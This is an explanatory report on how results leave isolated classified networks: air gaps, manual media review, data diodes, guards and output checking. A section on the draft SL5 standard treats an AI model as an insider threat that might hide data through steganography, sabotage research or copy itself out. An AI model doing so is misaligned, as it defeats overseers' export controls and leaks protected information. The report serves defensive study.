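# Moving results out of isolated networks: cross-domain transfer, media review and output checking

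## Isolated networks and the problem of taking results out

An isolated network is a group of computers that its owner has cut off from the internet and from other networks, because the information on it would do harm in the wrong hands. Governments keep military plans and intelligence on such networks. Research institutions use a looser form of isolation for patient records, and security specialists have begun to propose a very strict form for the most capable AI models. People who work on an isolated network produce things that others outside it need, such as a briefing, a table of results or a corrected piece of code, but any route that lets those out might also let out the information the network exists to protect.

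### Security domains and air gaps

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, defines a security domain as a system or collection of systems under one consistent security policy, which sets how secret the information inside may be, who may receive it and how staff must handle it. The glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, CNSS (2015), adds that a single authority administers the domain. There can be more domains than classification levels. An organisation's everyday OFFICIAL network and its SECRET network are two domains, but so are the SECRET networks of two different organisations. Two SECRET networks in one organisation are also separate domains if one is for Australian eyes only and the other holds material that foreign partners may see. Two networks at the same level can therefore need a controlled border between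 them. When one domain is more sensitive than its neighbour, practitioners call it the high side and the neighbour the low side.

The usual definition of an air gap comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). Two systems have an air gap between them if no physical connection joins them and data moves between them only manually, under human control. Shirey's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other. An air-gapped network can therefore still export files, even daily. If the two computers belong to different domains, Shirey adds, the transfer may involve a downgrade, meaning a decision to treat the information as less sensitive than before.

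The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker may use a badly controlled connection to steal or alter information, tamper with audit logs, interrupt critical systems, or reach a better protected network through a poorly protected one. An air gap removes the live connection that such attacks rely on. Someone can still bring in an infected USB stick, but the attacker then has great difficulty communicating with the malware and getting anything back from it. The discs and drives that people carry across become the weak point, so organisations guard them. A US military checklist item in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) requires staff to disable removable-media drives on machines connected to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, unless a local official has approved their use under Cyber Command's procedures.

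### Import and export

The main concern is malicious content when data enters an isolated network (from low to high security) and disclosure when it leaves. *Data Transfers* (2025), part of the security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), sets separate rules for each direction. Staff who import data to a classified system must scan it for malicious code and active content (code that runs by itself when someone opens the file), check its format and look for unexpected attachments. Staff who export data must check its protective markings (labels such as SECRET that show how to handle it), search it for keywords and keep it within size limits. A "trusted source", a designated person with authority to release information, must also approve any transfer from a classified system to a less secure one.

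Export checks are harder to automate than import checks. A virus does its damage whoever opens the file, so a scanner has something definite to look for, though a good attacker will disguise it. Whether a sentence gives away a secret depends on what the secret is and what the reader already knows. GCSB asks for somewhat less checking of highly formatted text, in which every field has a fixed set of permitted values, and acknowledges that looser text is difficult to check automatically. Export mistakes are also harder to repair, because staff can rebuild an infected computer but cannot undo a disclosure once an outsider has read the document.

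A cross-domain solution is the whole arrangement of hardware, filters, rules and reviewers that controls transfer between domains. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, its designers typically aim to protect the high side from threats that start on the low side, but the agency cautions that the high side can be a source of threats too. Threats from the high side are the main concern when taking results out.

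A failed export causes a data spill, in which protected information reaches a system that is not authorised to hold it. CNSS uses the term "spillage" for spills of classified information. A secret paragraph in an ordinary office mailbox is a security incident even if no spy was involved and nobody read it.

### Why a harmless file counts as classified

A file created on a SECRET network counts as SECRET until someone with the authority decides otherwise, even if it is only a lunch menu. *Trusted Download*, a procedure that the US Defense Security Service (DSS) issued for military contractors some time after February 2006, explains why. Most contractors' systems "cannot recognize or distinguish information based on content", so their operators must treat everything on a system as classified at the level for which it is approved.

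A file can also contain more than its visible text. DSS warned that on some older operating systems the slack space, the unused remainder of the last block of storage that a file occupies, could hold random bytes of classified data from the computer's memory. Presentation slides can hide text under a picture. Two unclassified files can make a disc classified if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, an effect known as aggregation. Under the DSS instructions for Unix systems, data that a reviewer cannot interpret is presumed to be classified at the level of the system. This includes compressed archives, binary databases and most executable programs, even if they contain nothing classified.

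GCSB's *Media Handling* (2025) assigns any storage medium connected to a more highly classified system that system's classification "until confirmed not to be the case", because data may have been copied to it while it was connected. The exception is where the equipment prevents writing to the medium, as with a read-only drive or a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction (NIST, *Data Diode*). The higher classification can also be hard to remove, because GCSB considers no wiping good enough to bring SECRET or TOP SECRET media below SECRET if they keep their contents without power.

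Treating every file on an isolated network as secret until someone confirms it is safe seems right as a default, because leaking a war plan may do far more harm than withholding a menu. But this caution becomes a greater burden when the work is meant to produce results for people outside, since someone must decide whether to release each page. The rule also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what would count as confirmation that a file is safe.

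### A careless user, a dishonest insider and compromised software

The answer depends on the threat. The mildest is a careless user who picks the wrong file, forgets the notes behind a slide, or doesn't notice that two tables together reveal sensitive information. Fairly simple checks work well against these mistakes because the evidence is usually easy to see. The checks that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends for manual exports include looking for unsuitable protective markings and, for SECRET systems and above, searching all the text for keywords. If a file fails, staff quarantine it until someone has reviewed it.

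A dishonest insider will have removed the marking and avoided the keywords. Shirey describes an inside attack as one by a person who is authorised to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever granted the authorisation did not approve. Such a person may know which checks lie ahead, and in a small team may be the one who carries them out. *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore emphasises giving people access only to the data they need and monitoring what they do with it. An export check cannot distinguish an insider from an outsider using a stolen password, but the centre notes that these measures also give some protection against such outsiders, and against those who have broken in by other means.

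Compromised software is the strangest of the three threats because everyone involved may be honest. The user exports the file she meant to export, but a program that helped to make it has hidden extra information inside, perhaps in the spacing or in the last digits of a column of numbers. This would be steganography, which CNSS defines as communication that hides its own existence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) would have organisations hold users accountable for every transfer they perform. That gives careless or dishonest users a reason to behave better, but it does nothing about a hidden message that the user doesn't know is there.

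An AI model can act as the compromised program, and has more opportunity to do so because it may have written the notes or code that the user wants to take out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced models, describes models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of a network as "a distinct form of insider threat". Such a model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an attacker might have tampered with it. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to address many of the same risks, and the first version of the standard contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

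### The SL5 Network and its Weight Enclaves

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term the draft takes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on the theft of AI models. Systems at this level are meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. Thiergart and colleagues picture an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders.

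The design places smaller isolated networks, called Weight Enclaves, inside a larger one, the SL5 Network. The SL5 Network is air-gapped from all external networks and may extend over several buildings in different cities, joined by encrypted links. A company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models there. The Weight Enclaves contain the systems that have direct access to a protected model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

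| | SL5 Network | Weight Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to protect | Research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models, as well as the enclaves inside it | The model weights themselves |
| Work done there | General research and development, including experiments that AI models write and run | Training, running and fine-tuning protected models, and studying their internal workings |
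| Code that may run | Unreviewed experimental code, in confined environments | Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature; no interactive programming |
| Location | May span several sites | One building for each enclave, with no direct network link to another enclave |

Each enclave has a hardware cap on outgoing bandwidth at its border, so that the weights could not be sent out over the network in any useful span of time. The outer border has to stop much smaller leaks. The assets that the draft lists for protection include research that would help a rival build a comparable model, and a training technique may fit on a single page.

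An evaluator's results would have to cross that outer border, but the draft offers little guidance on how. It prohibits external network connections. Its screening rules apply to incoming data, and it requires human review only of incoming data that an automatic detector has flagged. This gap is perhaps unsurprising in a preliminary version 0.1. The draft, published in March 2026, concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach the level by 2028 or 2029. It is a plan for future facilities and contains no record of actual exports from one.

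### What an evaluator might want to take out

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, who tests a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. If the model is kept in an SL5 Network, most of the evidence is there too. The evaluator might reasonably ask to take out any of the following.

| Material | What it could disclose |
|---|---|
| Notes | Training methods, unannounced abilities, project names or security arrangements, in free prose |
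| Scores | How capable an unreleased model is and, over many tests, how fast it is improving |
| Code | The developer's internal software, if the evaluator's tests call on it or borrow from it |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | Material for imitating the model, confidential text that the model repeats, or dangerous instructions that a test drew out of it |
| Logs | Machine names, file paths, the scale of the hardware, and sometimes a password or key |
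| Internal measurements, such as the activity of the model's artificial neurons | The model's size and design and, in sufficient quantity, clues to its weights |

Transcripts are often the best evidence an evaluator has, but they are hard to release. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since an adversary could use them to reverse engineer the model or to distil it by training an imitation on its answers. Internal measurements may be even harder to release, because they are long arrays of numbers that no reviewer can read, and under the old DSS presumption they would stay inside the network. A short table of scores is far easier to release, but if the evaluator releases nothing else, the public has to take the scores on trust.

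There are four main ways to make such an export safe. In manual media review, people read every file before it leaves on a disc, a drive or paper. An engineered transfer pipeline relies on equipment: data diodes, and guards that inspect content and pass only what their rules allow. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, whatever the data contains, which works only if the secret is much larger than any legitimate result. Output checking, used in secure environments for research on personal data, permits only defined kinds of result and requires a trained person independent of the analyst to decide on each release.

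Organisations usually combine several controls. Federated Analytics' *Egress Patterns*, a catalogue of ways for results to leave isolated research environments, includes a semi-automated method in which a person checks results with the help of a risk tool. The New Zealand export rules apply size limits, keyword searches and human approval to the same file. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly warns in *Cross domain approach and architecture* against thinking of cross-domain security as a single appliance that sits between two networks and removes the risk.

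## The case for having people read everything that leaves

The main argument for manual media review is that only someone who knows the subject can judge what a sentence reveals, so such a person should read everything before it leaves. A computer can search a file for the word SECRET or for a list of project names, but a document can reveal a secret without containing any of them. Suppose an engineer writes that a test has slipped from March to June because a supplier delivered a part late. No keyword list would stop that sentence, but a colleague on the project might know that the supplier makes only one kind of part, and that its use in the project is classified. The same colleague could also clear a page full of alarming words because every fact on it is unclassified under the project's rules.

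DSS built its Trusted Download procedure on that argument. A contractor's system could not distinguish secret content from harmless content, so the agency gave the job to a "Knowledgeable User". This was a user of the system who was an expert in its subject matter and had extensive knowledge of the relevant security classification guides. These official documents list which facts about a programme are secret and at what level. A security officer also had to train the reviewer in how files can leak.

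DSS was describing the systems of its day. Current language models can interpret a document's meaning, and one with access to the classification guide could probably flag the engineer's sentence. The case for a human reviewer now rests more on the reviewer's unwritten knowledge and on having someone accountable for the decision.

Manual review also needs no permanent connection between two networks, so it gives an outside hacker no new route in. It suits unusual documents, which output checking would exclude. A reviewer can delete one sentence and release the rest of a report, whereas a simple filter would block the whole file.

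### The Trusted Download procedure

DSS listed thirteen steps for Windows systems. In condensed form, the reviewer worked as follows.

1. She took a new disc or drive, which could not hold remnants of earlier files.
2. If there were several files to export, she created an empty folder and put them all in it, so that no stray file went with them.
3. She converted each file to one of five simple formats: plain text, HTML (the format of web pages), or a JPEG, BMP or GIF image. Spreadsheets and databases became plain text.
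4. She read every file in full, using a program able to display everything in it, and made sure that the file names gave nothing away.
5. She copied the files to the new medium with a standard command and write-protected it at once, so that nobody could add to it.
6. She listed the contents of the medium to confirm that it held only the intended files, then ran a command that compared each copy with its original.
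7. She labelled the medium with the correct classification.
8. She recorded what data she had released, who had taken part and on what date, and kept the record with the system's audit files.

The third step, conversion to plain text, removes many of the things a reader might miss, because plain text has far fewer hiding places than a word-processor document. DSS warned that almost every application stores information in its own way, and that some hide information about a file inside the file or do things that "even the vendor cannot explain". A contractor who wanted to use another format or method needed the government customer to accept the extra risk in writing.

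The reviewer usually converted a file before reading it, but she read slides and drawings first. Saving a slide as an image merges its layers, so a reviewer can no longer pick out a classified item and remove it. She began in PowerPoint, where she read the headers, footers, notes and master slides (the templates behind the visible ones). She then selected everything on each slide and split grouped objects until no groups remained. She pressed the tab key to move from one object to the next. If an outline appeared with nothing visible inside it, she moved the object, brought it forward or changed its colour until she could see it, or she deleted it. She saved the slide as an image only after finishing these checks.

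Word documents needed similar treatment. The reviewer displayed hidden text and tracked changes, and looked through the comments, footnotes and document properties. She deleted embedded objects other than clip art and decorative lettering, and checked that nothing was hidden behind the ones she kept. She then saved the document afresh, because Word's Fast Save feature could leave deleted text in the file. A GIF image can contain several frames, and DSS cautioned that Microsoft's Photo Editor did not display them all.

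Reading a file in this sense is more like forensic work than proofreading. The reviewer needs to understand both the subject and file formats, and one person may not understand both. For example, an expert who knows every secret in the programme might still miss one in the second frame of a GIF and release it.

### Code, archives and unreadable data

The presumption that unreadable data is classified affected software most. Under the Windows procedure, contractors could not export executable programs. Instead, the reviewer read and released the source code, the text that programmers write, and someone outside recompiled it into a program that runs. People can follow source code in a way they cannot follow the finished program. Recompiling outside also leaves behind anything that a tampered compiler on the classified system might have added, but it does not protect against a message hidden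 in the source code itself.

The instructions for Unix systems covered an unusual case, in which the source code is classified but the official guidance says the compiled program is not. DSS let the program out after the reviewer had examined it in a hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes. This inspection can find a project name that the compiler left in the file, but it is a much weaker check on what the program's instructions disclose, because few reviewers could work that out from the bytes.

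Reviewers had to unpack compressed archives, read the contents and transfer them uncompressed. They exported binary databases to plain text and read the text. For pictures and films, they had to make sure that the format carried no internal annotations, because only a specialised viewer would display these and DSS considered them a significant threat. If a Unix reviewer found unintended data on the medium, she had to treat the medium as classified and could never use it for a trusted download again.

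These rules make it clear that anything the reviewer cannot understand stays inside. They can also be wasteful. A contractor with a harmless binary file had to find a readable version or leave it behind.

### Paper and the sampling problem

DSS described only one way of removing unclassified information from a classified system as "SAFE". The contractor printed the material, a Knowledgeable User read the printout, and someone scanned the pages into the less classified system. Printing removes deleted text, file properties, covered layers and random bytes in slack space. The reviewer reads the same pages that are scanned, whereas with an electronic file she has to trust her software to display everything. Printing would not remove a message that someone had hidden in the visible text.

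Although DSS considered printing the safest method, it required reviewers to read only 20% or more of a large printed product, and the rest could leave unread. For electronic files, they had to read everything and "not just random samples".

Sampling detects a problem that runs through a whole document but is poor at finding a single bad paragraph. If one page of a long printout contains a secret and the reviewer picks a fifth of the pages at random, she has an 80% chance of missing it. With three such pages, she still misses all of them about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and with ten, about one time in nine.

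The rule probably made more sense for the material that contractors had in mind. The government manual behind the procedure allowed approved sampling techniques to verify that large volumes of output were properly marked. If a simulation prints 5,000 pages of similar figures, a sample can show whether the batch as a whole is unclassified. A 500-page technical report is different, because each page may disclose something new. The exception also shows that full reading is harder to justify for large outputs, since DSS gave it up where it would have taken longest.

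### From Trusted Download to Assured File Transfer

DSS (2019) renamed the Trusted Download procedure Assured File Transfer in version 2.0 of its security manual for contractors. The agency became the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) later that year, and DCSA (2020) published version 2.1. Many of the old steps survived almost word for word, including the five formats, the fresh media and the search for invisible objects on slides. The 2020 edition suggested opening GIFs in Netscape, a web browser whose development had ended in 2008. That detail is minor, but new versions of an application can bring new places for information to hide, and a reviewer with an old checklist may not look there.

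DCSA made larger changes to who does the work. It divided the Knowledgeable User's job between a data transfer agent, who understands the risks of moving files and carries out the procedure, and a subject matter expert, who makes sure that someone has reviewed the file and removed all programme-related data. Agents need training and a written appointment, and companies should have as few of them as possible. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* has spaces for three signatures. A manager requests the appointment and promises that staff will make such transfers "only when absolutely necessary", the agent accepts responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the classification guides.

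For transfers from a higher to a lower classification, DCSA also required two authorised people to be physically present throughout. The log had to include both their names, the file's name, format and classification, its source and destination, the number of copies, the person who asked for the transfer and the reason the mission needed it. In 2019 the two-person rule also covered transfers between systems of the same classification, but the 2020 edition dropped that requirement.

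The 2020 manual continued to treat printing as a special case, exempting printed material from the Assured File Transfer rules on the ground that paper removes the weaknesses of electronic media. The manual's transfer rules called for a comprehensive review of the printout and set no 20% minimum.

Both editions recommend, as a "community best practice", an automated review tool over a manual process such as a checklist, which is somewhat at odds with the case for human reading. The agency described manual transfers as slow and labour-intensive, and warned that careless methods, shortcuts and untrained users had compromised information vital to national security. It gave no figures, so we can't tell how often a trained and careful reviewer fails. The agency still required a comprehensive review whatever the procedure, so the tools didn't replace the reader. It seems sensible for software to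 look for hidden slides and leftover comments, which people overlook, and for the expert to judge what the words disclose.

Other parts of the US military also find the manual process burdensome. In *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, Mohseni (2025) describes burning CDs by hand to move data between unclassified and classified systems as a cumbersome "sneaker-net". The article is a Defense Information Systems Agency announcement of a faster, automated route, so the agency has a reason to present the old one unfavorably.

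DCSA has since replaced the manual with the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide, according to its web page on the NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO). That office sets computer security guidance for the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the US scheme for contractors with classified work. DCSA distributes the guide on request or through the online system where contractors apply for authorisation, but does not post it publicly. The 2020 rules describe current practice only where the new guide has kept them.

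The guide was still new in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The programme then had about 4,550 active classified systems. Leonard Moss, speaking for industry, wanted DCSA's regional offices to enforce the guide as guidance, not as new requirements. He also asked how contractors should handle high-to-low transfers for software licences and firmware updates when they cannot use an internet connection for validation. Contractors still needed further guidance on some transfers after some two decades of written procedure.

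### SIPRNet after the 2010 leaks

Review cannot prevent a leak if users can copy files out without it. In 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of US military reports and diplomatic cables. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied them from SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, in part by burning them to disc. Manning had authorised access and a workstation that could write to discs, so no reviewer saw the files.

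US Cyber Command's Communications Tasking Order 10-133, from the same year, dealt with the copying itself. DSS's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* lists what companies with a SIPRNet connection had to do. They first had to suspend all transfers from the network until DSS had approved new procedures. They then disabled writing to all removable media by default and tested that the block worked. A company whose staff still needed to write files had to list those people by name and get a letter from its government customer accepting the risk. It also kept a logbook recording each transfer's time, the document's subject, type and size, the recipient, the person who made the copy and the computer's serial number.

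The approach has lasted. The June 2026 checklist on STIG Viewer gives inspectors five things to confirm:

- writing to removable media is off by default on every machine connected to SIPRNet;
- device-control software permits exceptions only with specific approval;
- the official responsible for the system has approved each person who may transfer data;
- the security manager keeps a list of those people;
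- the same official has approved written procedures for using removable media.

None of the five items concerns whether anyone reads the files. A local procedure may well require it, but a site could pass inspection on every item while one approved person copies whatever she likes. The order does reduce a large population of possible exporters to a short list. It would probably have stopped an analyst in Manning's position, unless a superior had put that analyst on the list. The logbook makes bulk copying by a listed person easier to notice, if she records it honestly.

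### Signed approvals in Australia

Under the Australian Signals Directorate's June 2026 rules, a "trustworthy source", such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, must review data, authorise its export and digitally sign it before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. A digital signature is a code computed from the exact contents of a file and a private key that only the signer should hold. Staff check the signature when they export the file. If someone has altered or replaced the file since its approval, the check fails and the file goes into quarantine.

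With a signature, the person who carries the disc cannot change what the reviewer approved without detection. Trusted Download had no equivalent safeguard. Its comparison of copies with originals could catch a copying error, but the same person reviewed the files and ran the comparison, and a dishonest one could have changed both the original and the copy.

The keyword search can still catch a stray marking on page 90 that a tired reviewer missed, but it cannot search photographs or scanned maps. The Directorate separately requires procedures to keep information for Australian eyes only, in "textual and non-textual formats", off unsuitable foreign systems.

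Organisations must log every import and export. Ideally the log records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where it came from and went, when, why and how. Staff verify at least part of the log each month, and all of it for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, to look for abuse of transfer privileges and unusual patterns. By then a leaked document may have been out for a month and be impossible to recall. The check is more useful against repeated theft, because an insider who takes a little each week must expect somebody to look at the pattern.

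Australia requires a trustworthy source to review everything that leaves its most secret systems, but that source does not strictly have to be a person. The rules limit the role to "people and services" that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised, so an organisation could assign the review to software.

### What a second person adds

Dual authorization and two-person integrity are different arrangements, though people often treat them as the same. In DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a set of answers to contractors' questions, dual authorization means that two authorised people must approve an action before it can happen. For example, only a data transfer agent may copy files from a classified system to removable media, and only the security manager or a delegate may enable writing to that media. Two-person integrity means that two authorised people are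 physically present throughout the process.

The two arrangements have different weaknesses. Under dual authorization, the system can prevent the agent from acting alone, but the security manager may grant permission without seeing any of the files. Under two-person integrity, the second person can see which files go on to the disc, but nothing forces her to pay attention. An organisation can use both, but few export rules require either.

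| Rules | Do they require two people? |
|---|---|
| Trusted Download, from after February 2006 | No. One Knowledgeable User could carry out the whole procedure |
| Assured File Transfer, 2019 edition | Yes, for transfers to a lower classification and between systems of the same classification |
| Assured File Transfer, 2020 edition | Yes, but only for transfers to a lower classification |
| Contractor checklist for CTO 10-133 | No. It requires named people and a logbook |
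| SIPRNet checklist, June 2026 | No. It requires individual approval and a list |
| Australian guidelines, June 2026 | Not expressly. A person or service must authorise exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems in advance |

A second reader helps most against honest mistakes. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one sensitive passage in ten. If an equally careful colleague reads the same files independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. Real pairs will do worse, because two people from the same project who use the same software and checklist tend to miss the same things. The 2020 rules require the second person to be present and to verify the transfer, but do not explicitly require her to read every file again. If she only watches, the pair may still miss close to one passage in ten. A second reader also doesn't help catch information that neither reader can see.

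The second person mainly makes things harder for a dishonest insider, who could previously have acted alone but must now deceive a colleague or recruit one, and the colleague may report the approach. If the two collude, the protection disappears, and the log still looks correct because it contains both names. DCSA's advice to appoint few transfer agents limits how many people can take data out, but in a small team the same pairs will work together repeatedly, and they may become friends who do not like to question each other.

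Habit can weaken the rule even when both reviewers are honest. After 500 harmless files, both expect the next one to be harmless, and each may assume that the other has looked properly. An organisation could counter this by rotating the pairs, by having the second reviewer decide before hearing the first one's decision, or by occasionally planting a file with a known secret to see whether anyone catches it. All of these take time from people who already have a lot to read, and none of the rules in the table requires them.

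## The case for an engineered transfer pipeline: data diodes, guards and filters

An engineered transfer pipeline is a permanent route between two domains. The main argument for using equipment to check exports is that a guard applies the same rule to the five-hundredth file as to the first, while human reviewers get tired. The pipeline can also include a human approval step where the rules require one.

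Reviewers let secrets through, but they also hold back too much. Arnold (2016), in *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, a report for a US Army research centre, cited anecdotal evidence that security officers tend to withhold files they are unsure about, even ones that may well be unclassified. A guard applies the same rules whoever is on duty, but it also repeats any error in them. For example, if its keyword list lacks a project's new code name, the guard will let that name through in every file until someone updates the list.

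A pipeline can also replace most transfers by removable media. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a disc or drive carried between two networks still briefly creates a logical connection between them, and malware can cross on it. Without extra controls, these transfers bypass the content filtering, detailed audit and origin checks that a pipeline can apply at a single point. Once the pipeline works, an organisation can disable removable media on nearly all its machines.

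A pipeline also keeps a better record than a person with a logbook, who can forget an entry or leave one out on purpose. It can log every file, every filter's decision and every change to its own settings. ASD recommends that different people administer the firewalls, the core of the system and the audit, so that no one person can alter the whole path. This extends the two-person idea from the files to the equipment that checks them.

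### How a data diode works

A data diode physically restricts data to one direction. In a common design, which Arnold described, a fibre-optic link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A software fault or stolen password can't reverse the flow, because someone would have to add hardware to send light back. A firewall can also enforce a one-way rule, but an attacker or a careless administrator might change that setting.

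Most network software can't use such a link directly. Computers usually exchange files over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives and the sender resends any that is missing. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so even the opening handshake fails.

Designers therefore put a proxy, an intermediary computer, on each side of the diode. The sending proxy accepts the file from its own network over an ordinary two-way connection, then sends it across the diode using the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which doesn't wait for replies. The receiving proxy reassembles the pieces and sends the file on to its destination over a new two-way connection.

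The sender gets no confirmation that the file arrived. The receiver can detect damage with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, but it can't request another copy. Arnold listed three remedies: use several diodes at once, send to several receivers, or send the file several times. None guarantees delivery, but they can help a great deal. Suppose a link loses one packet (a small unit of data) in a thousand at random, and a file fills 10,000 packets. The chance that every packet arrives is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. If the sender transmits each packet twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a million, and the whole file arrives about 99% of the time.

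Forward error correction can give similar protection to sending everything twice, with less traffic. The sender computes extra packets that the receiver can use to rebuild lost ones. In the simplest version, it sends packet A, packet B and a third packet that records, bit by bit, where A and B differ. If one of the three is lost, the receiver can work it out from the other two. This adds 50% to the traffic, rather than 100%. Neither method helps if the receiving proxy is switched off for the whole transmission.

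Diodes were also awkward to buy and use when Arnold wrote. Many defence applications used TCP and would have needed code changes to work with a diode. There was no standards body, so every product was proprietary, which raised costs and stopped different makers' products from working together.

### What an outward diode protects

Many diodes point inward, from the low side to the high side. The US Army's Tactical Army Cross Domain Information Sharing cable, for example, passes soldiers' positions from unclassified radios to devices on a secret network. The hardware prevents any secret from leaving by the same route.

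A diode that points outward, from the high side to the low side, gives the opposite protection. Outsiders can't use the link to attack or probe the high side, or to send commands to malware there, but any file that reaches the transmitter goes out, however sensitive it is. This suits a power station operator who wants to publish turbine readings and worries more about sabotage than disclosure. A network that exists to keep secrets also needs a control in front of the diode to block files that must not leave.

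Most networks also need to receive data. For two-way transfer, ASD recommends physically separate paths, commonly a pair of diodes, with independent filters for each direction.

Together, however, the two paths form a loop. One of the main threats ASD lists is an attacker on the low side who gets malicious software in through the import path and leaks data through the export path. Both diodes work perfectly throughout such an attack, but every command and every stolen file still has to get past a filter.

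Some designs place an intermediate zone between two diodes that point the same way, called a diode sandwich. In an export, the high side sends a file through the first diode into the zone, filters there inspect it, and the second diode carries the approved version out. If a malicious file takes control of a filter, the attacker can't get back into the high side through the first diode. The diodes make the filters safer to run, but they don't ensure that the filters make correct decisions, and a compromised filter could still release whatever the high side sends it.

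### The path of one report

A guard decides whether data may be released by examining its content and applying a release policy, while a firewall mainly controls which computers may connect and by which protocols. Arnold added that guards have to meet higher assurance requirements than firewalls and are tested more extensively.

Suppose an engineer on a SECRET network has written a two-page Word report on a radar repair, and a depot on an unclassified network needs it. Systems vary, but the sequence below follows the functions ASD sets out.

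The pipeline blocks everything by default. When the engineer submits the report, it checks her identity, her permission to send files to the depot and which system the report came from. Her computer's network connection ends at the pipeline, which extracts the file and will later send it on in new traffic of its own. This step, known as a protocol break, discards anything hidden in the structure of the original network packets.

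A filter then takes the Word file apart, processes any embedded spreadsheet or picture separately, discards whatever doesn't fit the format's specification, and builds a clean copy. Alternatively, it converts the report to a simpler format. ASD favours conversions that keep the meaning of a document but change its underlying data and metadata (information about the file, such as its author). The filter can do in seconds much of what a Trusted Download reviewer did by hand. It may also damage a table or blur a photograph, and ASD wants organisations to warn users about such changes.

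The guard next compares the result with a schema, a precise description of the permitted structure. The schema for repair reports might allow a title of up to 100 characters, a date, an equipment number from a fixed list and body text, with no attachments. The guard blocks any file that contains anything else.

The guard then checks the report's label, which someone with the authority has already set to unclassified. The guard can confirm that the depot's network may receive files with that label, but not that the label is correct. The next check is a keyword search, which practitioners call a dirty-word filter. As in a manual export, it mainly catches honest mistakes.

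Where the rules require it, a person now reads the report. ASD calls this Reliable Human Review, but cautions that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help. They can become less reliable when the material is longer or arrives more often. The reviewer still has to be an expert in the subject, but the equipment leaves fewer places where content could be hidden, so she can spend more time on what the report means.

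She should read the converted version, since that is the one that will leave and the conversion could have introduced an error. Before release, the pipeline confirms that the file has passed through every required filter, for instance by checking a digital signature from the software that coordinates them. The report then crosses the outward diode, and the proxy on the low side delivers it to the depot.

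The pipeline should hold back the report if a filter rejects it or crashes. Deciding how much to tell the user is harder. ASD advises against security-related feedback after a failed transfer, because an attacker could use it to improve the next attempt. The US Air Force's ISSE guard has an optional component that instead shows users what the automatic filters flag, so they can adjust their work. This spares honest engineers frustration, but it also lets a dishonest one practise getting past the filters. An organisation could reduce the risk by logging every attempt and investigating users who keep changing the same file until it passes.

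The log should record each filter's decision and the details that staff would note for a manual transfer. Filters that handle complex formats should reset between sessions so that a malicious file can't affect the next session.

### Fixed-format messages and free text

The body of the radar report is the hardest part to guard, because a schema can limit its length and characters but not its meaning. ASD notes that as data becomes more complex, confidence in the checks falls and the risk of a leak rises. It therefore advises designers to restrict the types of data that a cross-domain solution accepts.

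A fixed-format message avoids most of the difficulty. For example, a message might report a supply truck's number, its latitude and longitude to a hundredth of a degree, and one of four fuel levels. The guard can check every field in full. The truck must be on a list of vehicles whose positions are releasable, the coordinates must fall within a permitted area, and the fuel level must be one of the four allowed words. The guard can also round the coordinates if the recipient needs only a rough location.

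The position and fuel fields allow about 2.6 billion combinations, which is only 31 bits of information. If the designers add a comment field of 300 characters, each chosen from a set of 64, it can hold 1,800 bits, as well as an ordinary English sentence that gives away the purpose of the journey.

Fixed formats still depend on human judgement, but people exercise it before the first message goes out, when they decide which trucks belong on the list. If they include a truck whose movements reveal a secret operation, the guard will release every correctly formatted message about that truck's movements.

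Radiant Mercury, a guard owned by the US government, handles some data of this kind. According to Arnold, it can move properly marked data in both directions between classified and unclassified networks. Its users included the Army's Blue Force Tracking programme, which follows the positions of friendly forces, and the Navy's Automatic Identification System, which tracks ships. But Arnold found that the Army's Intelligence and Security Command appeared to have certified it only for transfers into classified networks. He thought approval for outward transfers, which exports would need, was possible but would probably be difficult.

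The Information Support Server Environment (ISSE) began in 1988 as a guard for US air forces in Europe, used only to distribute threat updates. It later came to handle more than 140 file types, including Office documents, images, databases and chat. Each path through the system can have its own security policy. When a filter flags a file, ISSE moves it from the queue to a reviewer's inbox, and a site can require one or two people to review transfers.

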